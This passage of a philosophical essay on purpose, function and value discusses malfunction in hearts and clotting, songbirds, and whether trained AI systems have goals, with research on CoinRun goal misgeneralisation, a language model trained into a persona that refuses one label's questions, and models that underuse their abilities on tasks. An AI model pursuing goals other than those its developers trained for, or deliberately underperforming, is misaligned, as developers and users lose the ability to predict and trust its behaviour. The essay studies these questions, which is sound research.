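2. Selection favoured hearts that could pump over hearts that couldn't, so the members of the favoured class are hearts with the ability to pump.
3. The baby's heart lacks this ability, so it isn't a member of the class.
4. It therefore doesn't have the function of pumping, and a thing can't fail to do what it was never for.

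An example about moths makes the second step more plausible. If selection favours dark moths over pale ones, a pale moth with dark parents is one of the moths being selected against, not a defective member of the favoured class.

Millikan can answer that membership in the class depends on origin, not ability. A badly misprinted dictionary, for example, is still a copy of the dictionary. Amundson and Lauder point out that anatomists can recognise a deformed heart by its ancestry and its relation to other structures, without considering its function. This is a good reply to the third step, because it explains why the baby's heart is still a heart. But ancestry alone doesn't supply a standard, since the pale moth also has dark ancestors. The dictionary comparison doesn't supply one either, because the misprinted copy is defective in virtue of the text its publisher intended, and natural selection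 involves no intention.

Millikan could simply define malfunction as the failure of an inherited part to do what explains why its ancestors spread. There would then be a fact about which hearts malfunction, and it would match what doctors say. This definition avoids Davies's objection, but it doesn't explain why a heart *ought* to do what earlier hearts did.

### Mistakes without minds

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, put error at the centre of their account. They propose that goal-directed activities share the capacity to go well or badly, and they leave it to biologists to discover the mechanisms responsible. One of their main examples is blood clotting, which nobody thinks involves beliefs or desires. A clot must form when there is an injury and not otherwise, and it must be neither too small nor too large.

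Hill and colleagues explain how a system without a mind can make a mistake. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, can detect an injury only indirectly. They react to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that comes into contact with the blood when a vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. A marker is distinct from what it indicates, is either a feature of it or regularly found with it, and is something the organism could use to achieve a goal. Similarly, a stretched stomach is a marker that an animal has eaten enough. An animal that kept eating until the nutrients reached its tissues, which takes hours, would eat far too much.

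A system can make mistakes because a marker can appear without the thing it normally indicates. The fatty plaques of heart disease can carry the same amino acid sequence as a wound, and platelets may then form a clot that blocks an uninjured artery. A thermostat can make the same kind of mistake when an ice cube cools its sensor but not the room.

But it isn't obvious why we should call the clot a mistake. Perhaps the platelets' goal is to form clots wherever the sequence appears, and they have succeeded. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy made a related objection to Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells with the same mechanisms it uses against infections, so Nagel apparently has to say that destroying those cells is its goal. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infections, but that the immune system can't tell the markers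 on the body's cells from those on an infection.

This answer assumes we already know what the goal is. Hill and colleagues take it from the organism's need to survive. They say they know of no argument against the claim that organisms have survival goals, and they don't appeal to selection, since by a part's "function" they mean what it contributes now. Their account of markers explains how a system can miss its goal, but it gets no further than the organisational account in explaining why survival should count as a goal.

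Animals that learn give better evidence of their goals. The worm *C. elegans* finds the bacteria it eats by smell. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worm approaches them and risks infection, but with experience it learns to avoid the smell. Hill and colleagues use this against the theory that fields direct behaviour, because the bacteria are the same and only the worm's response has changed. The change also helps to identify the worm's goal. If the worm had only been trying to reach the smell, it would have succeeded every time, and that success would not explain why it stopped. "Find food without getting infected" explains both the approach and the later avoidance. Platelets show no such change when they clot on a plaque, so we have less reason to say that they were responding to the wrong thing.

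Researchers have found signs of an inner standard in songbirds. A young male zebra finch learns his father's song by practising it thousands of times. In recordings from his brain, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when an attempt comes closer to the song he learned. An observer can therefore distinguish what the bird is trying to sing from what he actually sings. But meeting this standard doesn't guarantee that the song will serve its function, which is to attract a mate. If a father's song put females off, his son could achieve his own goal by copying it perfectly and still never find a mate.

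## Whether trained AI systems have goals of their own

Engineers don't set a neural network's goal the way they set the dial on a thermostat. They choose a score, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, often billions of them, in whatever direction improves the score. Someone who wants to know the finished network's goal could consult:

- the designers' intention;
- the reward that training increased, or the loss (a measure of error) that it reduced;
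- the network's behaviour, especially in situations unlike those in training; and
- its internal states, which may encode such things as the position of a target.

During training these often point to the same goal. When they differ, the accounts of goals and functions disagree about what goal the network has.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train neural networks, called agents, to play the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but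 they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' method, which compares how well agent and device descriptions predict a system's behaviour. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the system earns little reward and the agent description still predicts its behaviour better. The calculation is too large for CoinRun, so they tried it in a small maze. When they moved the goal, one policy kept going to the goal's old location, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another policy got stuck when its starting point changed, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07.

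Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores coins will still bump into many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, but in training the coin was always by the end wall, to the right, so the agent could have been heading for the coin, for the wall or simply right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". But their method trains two components, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's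 estimates were highest just before the wall, even though the actor ran through it, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

An agent trained on CoinRun may not represent the coin internally. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper programs to decide when a better player should take over from such an agent. A helper given the screen called for the better player 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal summary of the screen called less often with a coin present (6.1 per cent) than without one (13.4 per cent), and mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This evidence is indirect and concerns a single layer of the network. If they are right,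 it would be wrong to say that the agent saw the coin but preferred something else.

As with Wright's plankton and the lamp, moving the coin showed that the agent heads right but not why heading right had helped in training. It had helped only because it led to a coin.

Sometimes even the reward doesn't determine what would count as success. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never rewarded either colour or shape over the other. Anyone who calls choosing the gem a mistake has to appeal to what the designers wanted, and the designers might never have considered the question.

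### Preferences that outlast their reward

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices in 108 agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and retrained copies of each agent on a second object. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair.

They tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. Each object gets a score *s*, and the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

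P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

Brown and Young worked out a score for each object from an agent's choices between some pairs, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in the other pairs. If a red cross scores one point more than a black ring, and the ring one point more than a blue diamond, the agent should choose the cross over the ring about 73 per cent of the time and over the diamond about 88 per cent of the time. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time. Each agent had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so it had never needed to rank objects to earn reward.

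The rankings also depended on the agents' training histories. Agents kept favouring features of their first object after training stopped rewarding those features, and reversing the order of two objects that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. The most recent reward is therefore a poor predictor of what such an agent will pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agent in the yellow-gem experiment followed colour, so the bias presumably depends on details of the network and the objects.

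### Alice and Bob

Language models can also generalise in ways their trainers did not intend. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside "emergent misalignment", in which extra training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) constructed a simple case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly if the question is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. After 1,500 examples, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless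 of the name.

The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. The questions differed only in their labels, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

This looks very much like selection. In Barzdukas and colleagues' idealised model, let *w* be the probability that the AI answers as Alice, and *r* the extra reward that Alice earns on average. It follows that the odds on Alice, w/(1 − w), grow at a proportional rate of 2w(1 − w)r. This rate falls as Bob becomes rare, whereas the ratio of striped zebras to plain ones grew by a steady 5 per cent a generation, but in both cases the less successful type's share shrinks towards zero.

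Training did not reward Alice's refusals. They became universal only because they came with her correct answers, as the heart's thump comes with its pumping. On a selected-effect theory, refusing questions labelled B is therefore not the surviving policy's function, although the model does it every time. The experiment shows that training can select a whole pattern of behaviour because of one part of it, but since the researchers planted both characters, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

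### Looking for goals inside the network

A test of internal states might reveal a system's goal before the system meets a situation where that goal matters. Xu and Rivera take the probability of a policy if it had been chosen to do well on a "sparse" reward, which a system receives in only a few situations, and divide it by the policy's probability if the reward could be anything. Sparse rewards generally require a system to look further ahead. A classifier, a program trained to sort examples into types, estimates this ratio. If both kinds of reward are equally likely at the outset and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a sparse reward, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

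In a related test, they first tried to distinguish policies computed for a reward from random ones in 10,000 artificial worlds with ten states each. The best clue was that random policies more often stayed in one state for ever. They then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token, or piece of text, and others from their error on one random token per text. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, including among copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens per text between the two.

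Xu and Rivera describe these results as preliminary, and it is doubtful that the reasoning about rewards also applies to tokens. Earning a sparse reward may require planning, but predicting one random word of a text requires no more planning than predicting every word. The classifier detected traces of how the researchers had trained the model, which does not show whether the model had a goal or what that goal was.

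Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose maze-solving they had tested. The best probes identified the contents of a square about 70 per cent of the time, and their estimate of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average. Of the model's wrong moves, 58 per cent would have been right in the maze as the probe reconstructed it. Some of the errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

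That figure must include some coincidental matches, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. Changing the model's internal activity altered its moves only when Arghal and colleagues changed every layer at once, and they regard the causal link as unproven. The model also encodes its own position in the maze, so encoding a square's position is not enough to make that square the model's goal; the information must also steer what the model does.

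### How hard a model tries

To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieve with what they could achieve if they used all their relevant abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to stack two blocks into the highest possible tower. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was imprecise. Suppose that random pairs make towers averaging 15 centimetres, that the model measures well enough to average 17, and that its actual towers average 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of a task, such as finding the height of a single block.

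Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its block towers worse.

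The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. But the goal in the formula comes from the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues the set task only weakly, or that it pursues another goal as well.

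### Ends that belong to makers and users

On the artefact view, none of these results shows that a machine has ends of its own. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) cite Daniel Nicholson's view that the ends of ordinary artefacts come from their designers or users, and think this still holds for AI. A current system may become very skilled, but it normally learns within a range of variables and goals chosen by its designers. It does not build or repair what it runs on, and nothing about its own survival makes success matter to it. They also require that a system help to build whatever interprets its symbols, as genes help to build the machinery that reads them.

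López-Díaz and Gershenson present this as a fact about today's machines, not a limit on what anyone could build. A system that maintained itself, set its own standards and used them to anticipate future events could qualify, whatever it was made of. Their position is close to the theory of organisational closure.

The artefact view easily explains why the CoinRun agent fails when it runs past the coin, since the designers wanted it to get the coin. The view has more trouble explaining why the agent runs right, because no maker or user wanted an agent that goes right regardless of where the coin is. A defender can say that going right is only a defect, and that a clock that runs fast isn't aiming to be early. But the agent jumps over whatever blocks its way to the right, and a clock does nothing similar to stay fast. The agent's goal isn't part of the designers' purpose and can't be predicted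 from it. The defender's better reply is that the goal isn't the agent's *own*, because the agent gains nothing by reaching the end of the level. That is true, but the reply defines "own" by who benefits, and the question might instead be where the goal came from.

### Ends that come from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some machines acquire goals by learning. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them tasty. A visual state then comes to cause pecking *because* it occurs when red pellets are in view. For Dretske, the pecking is now an action.

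Butlin objects that this counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, learned to answer "panda" because of an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. During training, a program compared each answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. The network's answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

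In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the situation the system faces next, and learning takes account of this. In Q-learning, one common method, the system keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that will follow an action *a* in a situation *s*. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the new situation, *a*′ the best action there, and γ a discount on later rewards. Suppose three moves lead to a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. With practice, the estimates for the third, second and first moves settle at 10, 9 and 8.1. The system comes to make the first move because of what it leads to, although that move earns nothing itself. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and thinks it makes the system an agent in a minimal sense. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023),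 he adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

This explains well why a game-playing agent seems more purposeful than a photo-labeller. The distinction is harder to draw for language models, which developers usually train first to predict text and later by reinforcement learning. Training to predict text resembles AlexNet's training. But each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, so an early word can be useful for what it makes possible later. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded their model only for its answer, and it learned to begin with "I am Alice", which led to correct answers. That opening looks instrumental by Butlin's standard.

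If training history also determines which goal a system has, the CoinRun agent's goal is probably the coin, because going right earned a reward only when it led to the coin. The designers intended this goal too, but the argument depends on what was rewarded, not on what they intended. If a programmer had rewarded contact with the wall by mistake, the agent's goal would probably be the wall, whatever the programmer wanted.

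Garson's version of the selected-effect theory requires some members of a population to outlast others, but it doesn't require copying. Alice and Bob fit this description. Most training, however, gradually adjusts one set of numbers, and it isn't obvious what the competing members would be. Butlin avoids this difficulty by requiring a history of either learning or selection.

### Ends as the best prediction

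On the predictive view, the agent's goal is instead to go right, because "go right" predicts its path in the new levels better than "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation relies on this view, since it describes the agent's new goal as the one the agent "appears to optimize".

However, a mechanical description might work just as well. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is nearly as short as "get as far right as possible", so neither has a clear advantage, as with the two descriptions of the thermostat. The agent description is better only where the game requires varied manoeuvres that a short rule would miss. Langosco and colleagues' figure of 0.9999 comes from the small maze, so it doesn't show which description is better for CoinRun.

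The answer also depends on what one is trying to predict. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a network trained to play Go. John suggests that the shortest description of its internal numbers is what training optimised them for, plus random noise left over from their starting values. For the CoinRun agent, such a description would include the reward for coins, because that reward shaped the numbers. Someone predicting the agent's next move would do better with "go right". The predictive view therefore needs to define a goal as what best predicts *behaviour* in specified situations.

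### Verdicts on the same agent

Suppose that the agent jumps over a coin in the middle of a level, runs to the end and passes through the wall.

| Account | What the agent is after, or what its parts are for | Has it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact view (Nicholson) | Getting the coin, which is its makers' end | Yes, by its makers' standard |
| Self-correction (Nagel) | Going right, since it gets past obstacles and continues | No |
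| Prediction (Dennett) | Going right, if that predicts more than a mechanical rule does | No |
| Fields (McShea and Babcock) | Going right, if the layout of the level counts as a field that guides it | No |
| Selected effects (Garson) | Its parts are for getting the coin, if training counts as selection | Yes |
| Learning history (Butlin) | It is an agent, and its goal is the coin if past reward fixes the goal | Yes |
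| Causal role (Cummins) | Its parts have whatever role explains the ability under study, such as crossing a level | Not in itself |
| Organisational closure (Mossio and Bich) | It has no end of its own, because its running does not maintain it | Only by its makers' standard |
| Irreducible purposes (Sehon) | Nothing, since causes explain all that it does | No |

Some of these verdicts are compatible, since one can hold both that the network's parts are for getting coins and that its behaviour is directed at moving right. There is sharper disagreement over what changes when the training levels change. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread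 over only the last fifth of it.

The designers always wanted the agents to get the coin, and the reward was always for getting it. The old and new agents therefore have the same goal if goals are defined by the designers' intention or by the reward, and the new ones are better at achieving it. On the predictive view, they have different goals. An engineer needs the designers' standard to judge whether the first agent went wrong, but she needs the goal that predicts its behaviour to know what it will do in a level it hasn't seen.

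## Whether a theory of value needs teleology

Nobody benefits when the CoinRun agent ignores a coin and runs to the end of the level. Some philosophers think a goal always involves something good for someone or something, so they would conclude that reaching the end of the level can't be the agent's goal. If they are right about goals, biologists and engineers who attribute them are making value judgements. Others hold that nothing can be good or bad except in relation to an end. If so, a theory of value has to begin with a theory of ends. People often merge these two claims, but either could be true without the other.

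### The marble as an organ

Bedau argues that goals require value. After rejecting Nagel's ways of excluding the marble in the bowl, he asks what would make the marble part of a goal-directed system. It would be part of one if an animal's sense of balance depended on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, or if people set the bowl on a surface and watched the marble to see how steady the surface was. The marble would roll just as it did before, under the same forces, but it would now have a function and contribute to a goal. Bedau says the difference is that something benefits from the rolling. The animal keeps its balance, and the people learn how steady the surface is.

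One could reply that the marble now belongs to a more complicated system, and that this complexity gives it a goal. Bedau answers that a solar system with many planets, rings, moons and comets could contain a simple system that tends towards equilibrium, but neither system would have a goal.

This shows that complexity isn't enough, but it doesn't show that benefit was what was missing. The animal and the people already had goals, so the marble may have got its function from those goals, as Boorse would say. A case of benefit without a goal would help separate the two. For instance, rainwater runs into a hollow and keeps a tree alive, but reaching the hollow isn't the water's goal. Bedau can accept this example because he considers value necessary for a goal but not sufficient. To test his view, we need to look for goals that benefit nothing.

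He also has to explain what a benefit is. For Bedau, "X is good for Y" means roughly that:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own;
2. Y's good doesn't depend on any value that a third party places on Y; and
3. X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although a plant can't care about water. A flow of water also sustains the whirlpool above a bathtub drain, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. He admits that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would take a theory of value. His account therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether self-maintenance is enough to give a thing a good of its own.

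Another worry is that there may be no value in nature. Bedau quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who thinks that observers project value onto natural things and that no good or evil would remain if all consciousness disappeared. Bedau replies that he has only linked goals to value. Anyone who agrees with Callicott about value can say that observers project goals too, while anyone who thinks organisms really have goals must accept that they really have interests. He adds that the value in question isn't moral, and that biologists can find out by observation whether a plant is healthy. But if Callicott and Bedau are both right, every goal is extrinsic, because it depends on an observer's feelings.

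### Genes that spread by doing harm

A mouse normally passes each of its two copies of a chromosome to about half its young. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of mouse chromosome 17, the t-haplotype, that a male with one copy passes to 90 to 100 per cent of his young. Genes on the variant interfere with the swimming of all his sperm, but the sperm that carry the variant also have a protein that partly protects them. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. Biologists call such stretches of DNA selfish genetic elements because they spread without helping the organisms that carry them.

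Suppose that males with one copy pass the variant to 95 per cent of their young and females to 50 per cent, and that each mouse has two young on average. A male carrier then has 1.9 young with the variant and a female carrier has 1. While the variant is rare, the number of carriers grows by about 45 per cent per generation, even though the variant doesn't benefit the mice. The growth slows once carriers are common enough to mate with each other often and produce young with two copies.

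If a function is simply an effect that selection favoured, then disabling rival sperm is a function of the t-haplotype. In *Etiological Theories of Function*, Buller (1998) discusses a similar gene in fruit flies, which ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of a male carrier's working sperm. Godfrey-Smith proposed excluding such genes by requiring that a trait also contribute to the fitness of a larger system that contains it. Buller thinks Neander and Millikan probably intended this requirement, since their fuller definitions mention a contribution to ancestors or to those ancestors' fitness.

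Selection alone gave the wrong answer, so Godfrey-Smith had to add something like a benefit. This would favour Bedau if fitness were the same as value, but it isn't. A biologist can estimate how many offspring an animal will have without deciding whether having them is good for the animal, and spawning adds to a salmon's fitness although the salmon dies. A selected-effect theorist can therefore exclude the t-haplotype without mentioning anybody's good.

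The way biologists speak doesn't settle the question either. Buller says biologists reserve "function" for traits that are generally helpful. But Presgraves and colleagues describe certain fungal genes as making a "toxin" that spreads to all the developing spores and an "antidote" that stays in the spores that carry the gene. An antidote is surely *for* something. This one saves the spore that contains it, but only from a toxin the same gene produced.

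Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* recounts a better example from Bedau. Some of the crystals that form clay can replicate, and populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection. Millikan's requirement that the items be copies excludes the rock in the stream but not these crystals. They also seem to meet Godfrey-Smith's requirement, since a crystal's structure could help the whole crystal to replicate. Yet hardly anyone would say the structure has a purpose. Bedau can explain this by saying that nothing benefits. A selected-effect theorist could restrict functions to living things, but would then have to explain why life makes the difference.

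### Goals that benefit nobody

Bedau allows for some goals that do no good. In a note, he says it can be enough that a suitable person believed or intended that the system would be of value. A patient who takes a useless medicine therefore still has a goal, and so does a machine that never works. But nobody expected the CoinRun agent's habit of running right to help anyone, so Bedau would have to say that the agent only behaves as if going right were its goal. That may be correct, but one can attribute goals to predict behaviour without asking whether anyone benefits.

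The link seems closer in human action. Sehon already assumes that agents have goals of value. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, goes further and argues that to explain an action by its end is to cite the value the agent was trying to realise. An interpreter should look for the most valuable end the behaviour could serve, given a reasonable theory of the agent's beliefs and circumstances. Suppose Sally presses a key and deletes the philosophy paper she was about to submit. Pressing that key was a good way to delete the paper, but people who know Sally know that it mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive. It therefore makes more sense to say that she was trying to save the file and made a mistake than that she meant to delete it.

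This is a sensible way to interpret Sally, but it depends on what seems valuable to her, which may not be good for anyone. A smoker may light a cigarette while wishing she had no desire to smoke. Löhrer could say she values the relief. But if wanting something is enough to count as valuing it, the claim that every goal involves value becomes much less interesting, because it no longer implies that achieving the goal would benefit anything, which is what Bedau's marble was supposed to show.

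### Good of its kind

The claim that value needs ends has its classic defence in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argued that if a thing has a characteristic activity or function, its good lies in performing it well. A good flute player, for example, is one who plays the flute well. Since carpenters, shoemakers, eyes, hands and feet all have functions, he thought a human being must have one too. He took this to be activity guided by reason, because humans share life and growth with plants, and perception with horses and oxen. He concluded that the human good is to carry out this activity excellently over a complete life.

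Aristotle's step from the functions of hands and carpenters to a function of human beings is doubtful. Moosavi, following Nicholson, points out that we ascribe functions to the parts of organisms but not to whole organisms, unless they are also artefacts. According to Nicholson, this is because a function implies a benefit to something other than the thing that has it. Aristotle can reply that by "function" he meant a characteristic activity, not a use. But many activities are characteristic of human beings, including telling lies, so he still has to explain why reasoning well matters more.

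The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot start instead from how naturalists describe a species, in sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs". Thompson observed that such a sentence can be true even if most members of the species don't fit it, as when a naturalist says that mayflies breed shortly before dying, although most die too young to breed. Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), treated these descriptions as standards for individuals. A wolf that shares the food but doesn't join the hunt is defective, just as an oak with shallow roots is. Only features that matter to how the species develops, feeds, defends itself and reproduces set such standards. Human beings need one another's help and can't always get it by force, so they need to be able to rely on promises. Foot concluded that someone who breaks promises has a defect of the same general kind as the wolf's.

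The main objection is that what the kind needs may not be good for the individual. A honeybee's sting protects the colony, but using it can kill the bee. Foot knew this, and quoted Peter Geach's remark that an individual may likewise perish by being brave or just. She distinguished being good *as* a bee or a human being from getting a benefit. This answers the objection, but it means natural goodness can't supply the account Bedau needs of what is good *for* something.

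A defender can reply that, for human beings, living well includes acting for good reasons, so someone who survives by betraying a friend has lost part of her own good. John McDowell's example of a wolf that acquires reason shows the difficulty. The wolf may agree that wolves need to cooperate in the hunt, but still ask why *it* should join in if it can eat without doing so. Foot's answer is that reasoning about what to do is itself something people can do well or badly, and that acting justly is part of doing it well. This settles the question only for someone who already accepts it, and learning more about the human species will not persuade anyone else.

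Biology also supplies standards that few people would want to copy. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. If this is how lions reproduce, a male that spares the cubs seems defective. Foot could accept this, because human life is different. But deceit and violence have helped people reproduce too. We seem to need some view about which ways of living are good before we can decide that promise-keeping, and not deceit, belongs in the description of human life as a standard.

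### Norms from what action is

Christine Korsgaard derives norms from the nature of action rather than the nature of a species. She compares action to a house, among other things. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house because sheltering people is part of what makes something a house. If action also has a nature, its standards apply to anyone who acts, whatever they want.

Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, sets out her argument in five steps:

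1. When people freely choose an end and act for it, they must regard it as good, in the sense of worth choosing.
2. They can't regard it as good because they have noticed some goodness it already had. They must think that their choosing it makes it good.
3. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to thinking that her own choices make things good.
4. If she thinks this about her own choices, she must think it about other people's.
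5. Anyone who acts is therefore committed to thinking that everyone's choices make things good.

Fyfe applies this to Mike, a fairly well-off IT worker who pretends to be a firefighter to get a free haircut from a barber close to bankruptcy. A utilitarian would say the money would do more good if the barber had it. A Kantian such as Korsgaard objects that Mike bypasses the barber's will and treats him as a thing to use. Mike can't choose a haircut without treating his own choices as important, so he is inconsistent if he disregards the barber's.

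Fyfe considers the fourth step the most problematic. Without it, the argument supports something like Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism, in which people must value their own free choices but not other people's. He thinks defending the step requires replacing Davidson's causal theory of agency with a teleological one. The second step is no more secure, since a person who rescues a drowning child would normally say the child's life was already worth saving before she chose to save it.

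The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2006 why anyone should care about being an agent, even if every step of the argument is sound. Someone could be content to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without the aims that supposedly define action. Korsgaard's defenders reply that one can't ask for a reason without being an agent. That may show that the standards of agency are inescapable, but not that they have authority. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess can't escape the game, but he may have no reason to try to win.

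If Korsgaard is right, value depends on ends that people choose. The argument doesn't depend on what hearts are for or how wolves live, so a person could accept it and still think that all talk of purpose in biology is a metaphor.

### Utility without purposes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem seems to provide a way to measure value without referring to ends. Suppose Anna prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. We can give the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. To find the utility of the film, we offer her a choice between seeing the film for sure and a gamble that gives her either the concert or an evening at home. If she finds the two equally attractive when the chance of the concert is 70 per cent, the film has a utility of 0.7.

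If Anna's preferences satisfy the axioms, these numbers predict her other choices. She should prefer the film to a 50 per cent chance of the concert, which is worth only 0.5, and prefer an 80 per cent chance of the concert to the film. The axioms rule out cycles. They also require that she can compare any two options, that a sufficiently small change in the odds never reverses a strict preference, and that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions doesn't change which she prefers. None of the axioms mentions what concerts are for or what Anna needs as a human being.

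This probably does not amount to a theory of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* explains that axiology, or value theory in the narrow sense, mainly concerns which things are good and how good they are. The theorem gives conditions for Anna's preferences to be consistent, but does not establish whether concerts are better than films. Someone who consistently preferred her own ruin would still have a valid utility function. The numbers also can't show that Anna would enjoy a film more than her brother would, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes it legitimate to calculate with expected values.

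To get a theory of value, we could add that what is good for a person is whatever she prefers, or would prefer if she knew all the facts. But if a preference is only a pattern of choices, Shah's recipe gives every system a utility function, so a marble would benefit from rolling downhill. If a preference is a state of mind directed at an outcome, the marble has none, but value then depends on something very like a goal. The theorem is compatible with both readings, so it can't show that value is independent of ends.

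Pain is a better case for value without teleology. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, describes the usual view among philosophers of well-being that things can matter only to a being that can have good or bad experiences. A person with a headache can know that it is bad without knowing what heads or headaches are for. Some philosophers say it is bad because she wants it to stop, which would bring in a goal again. But it seems at least as natural to say that she wants it to stop because it feels bad. If so, some value is prior to any goal. This argument doesn't help Bedau with plants, which presumably feel nothing.

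### The charge of circularity

If Bedau explains goals by what is good for a thing, and Foot explains what is good by the ends of a species, the two theories together seem circular. Bedau answers, first, that his account of goals is circular only when combined with an account of value like Foot's, and there are many other accounts of value. Second, even in that combination, the details might prevent a circle. Third, even if the two theories are circular, he thinks they could still be informative, because we can understand goals without noticing that they involve value, and value without noticing that it involves natural functions.

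The first answer is correct. Someone who thinks that pain is bad whatever its purpose can use its badness to explain why avoiding injury is a goal. The third answer is right that concepts such as "buyer" and "seller" can depend on each other and still be useful. But we can watch money change hands without first knowing who the buyer is. The combined theory gives us no way to start in a disputed case such as Deacon's autogen, because we would have to know whether the autogen has a good in order to tell whether it has goals, and vice versa.

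Moosavi gives another answer, in defence of the claim that even organisms without feelings have interests. On this view, functions are evidence of interests but don't create them. To say that a root has the function of absorbing water is to assume that something benefits, and the only candidate here is the tree. Moosavi argues that this reasoning doesn't beg the question, because philosophers of biology have independent reasons, unrelated to whether trees have interests, to accept or reject this account of functions.

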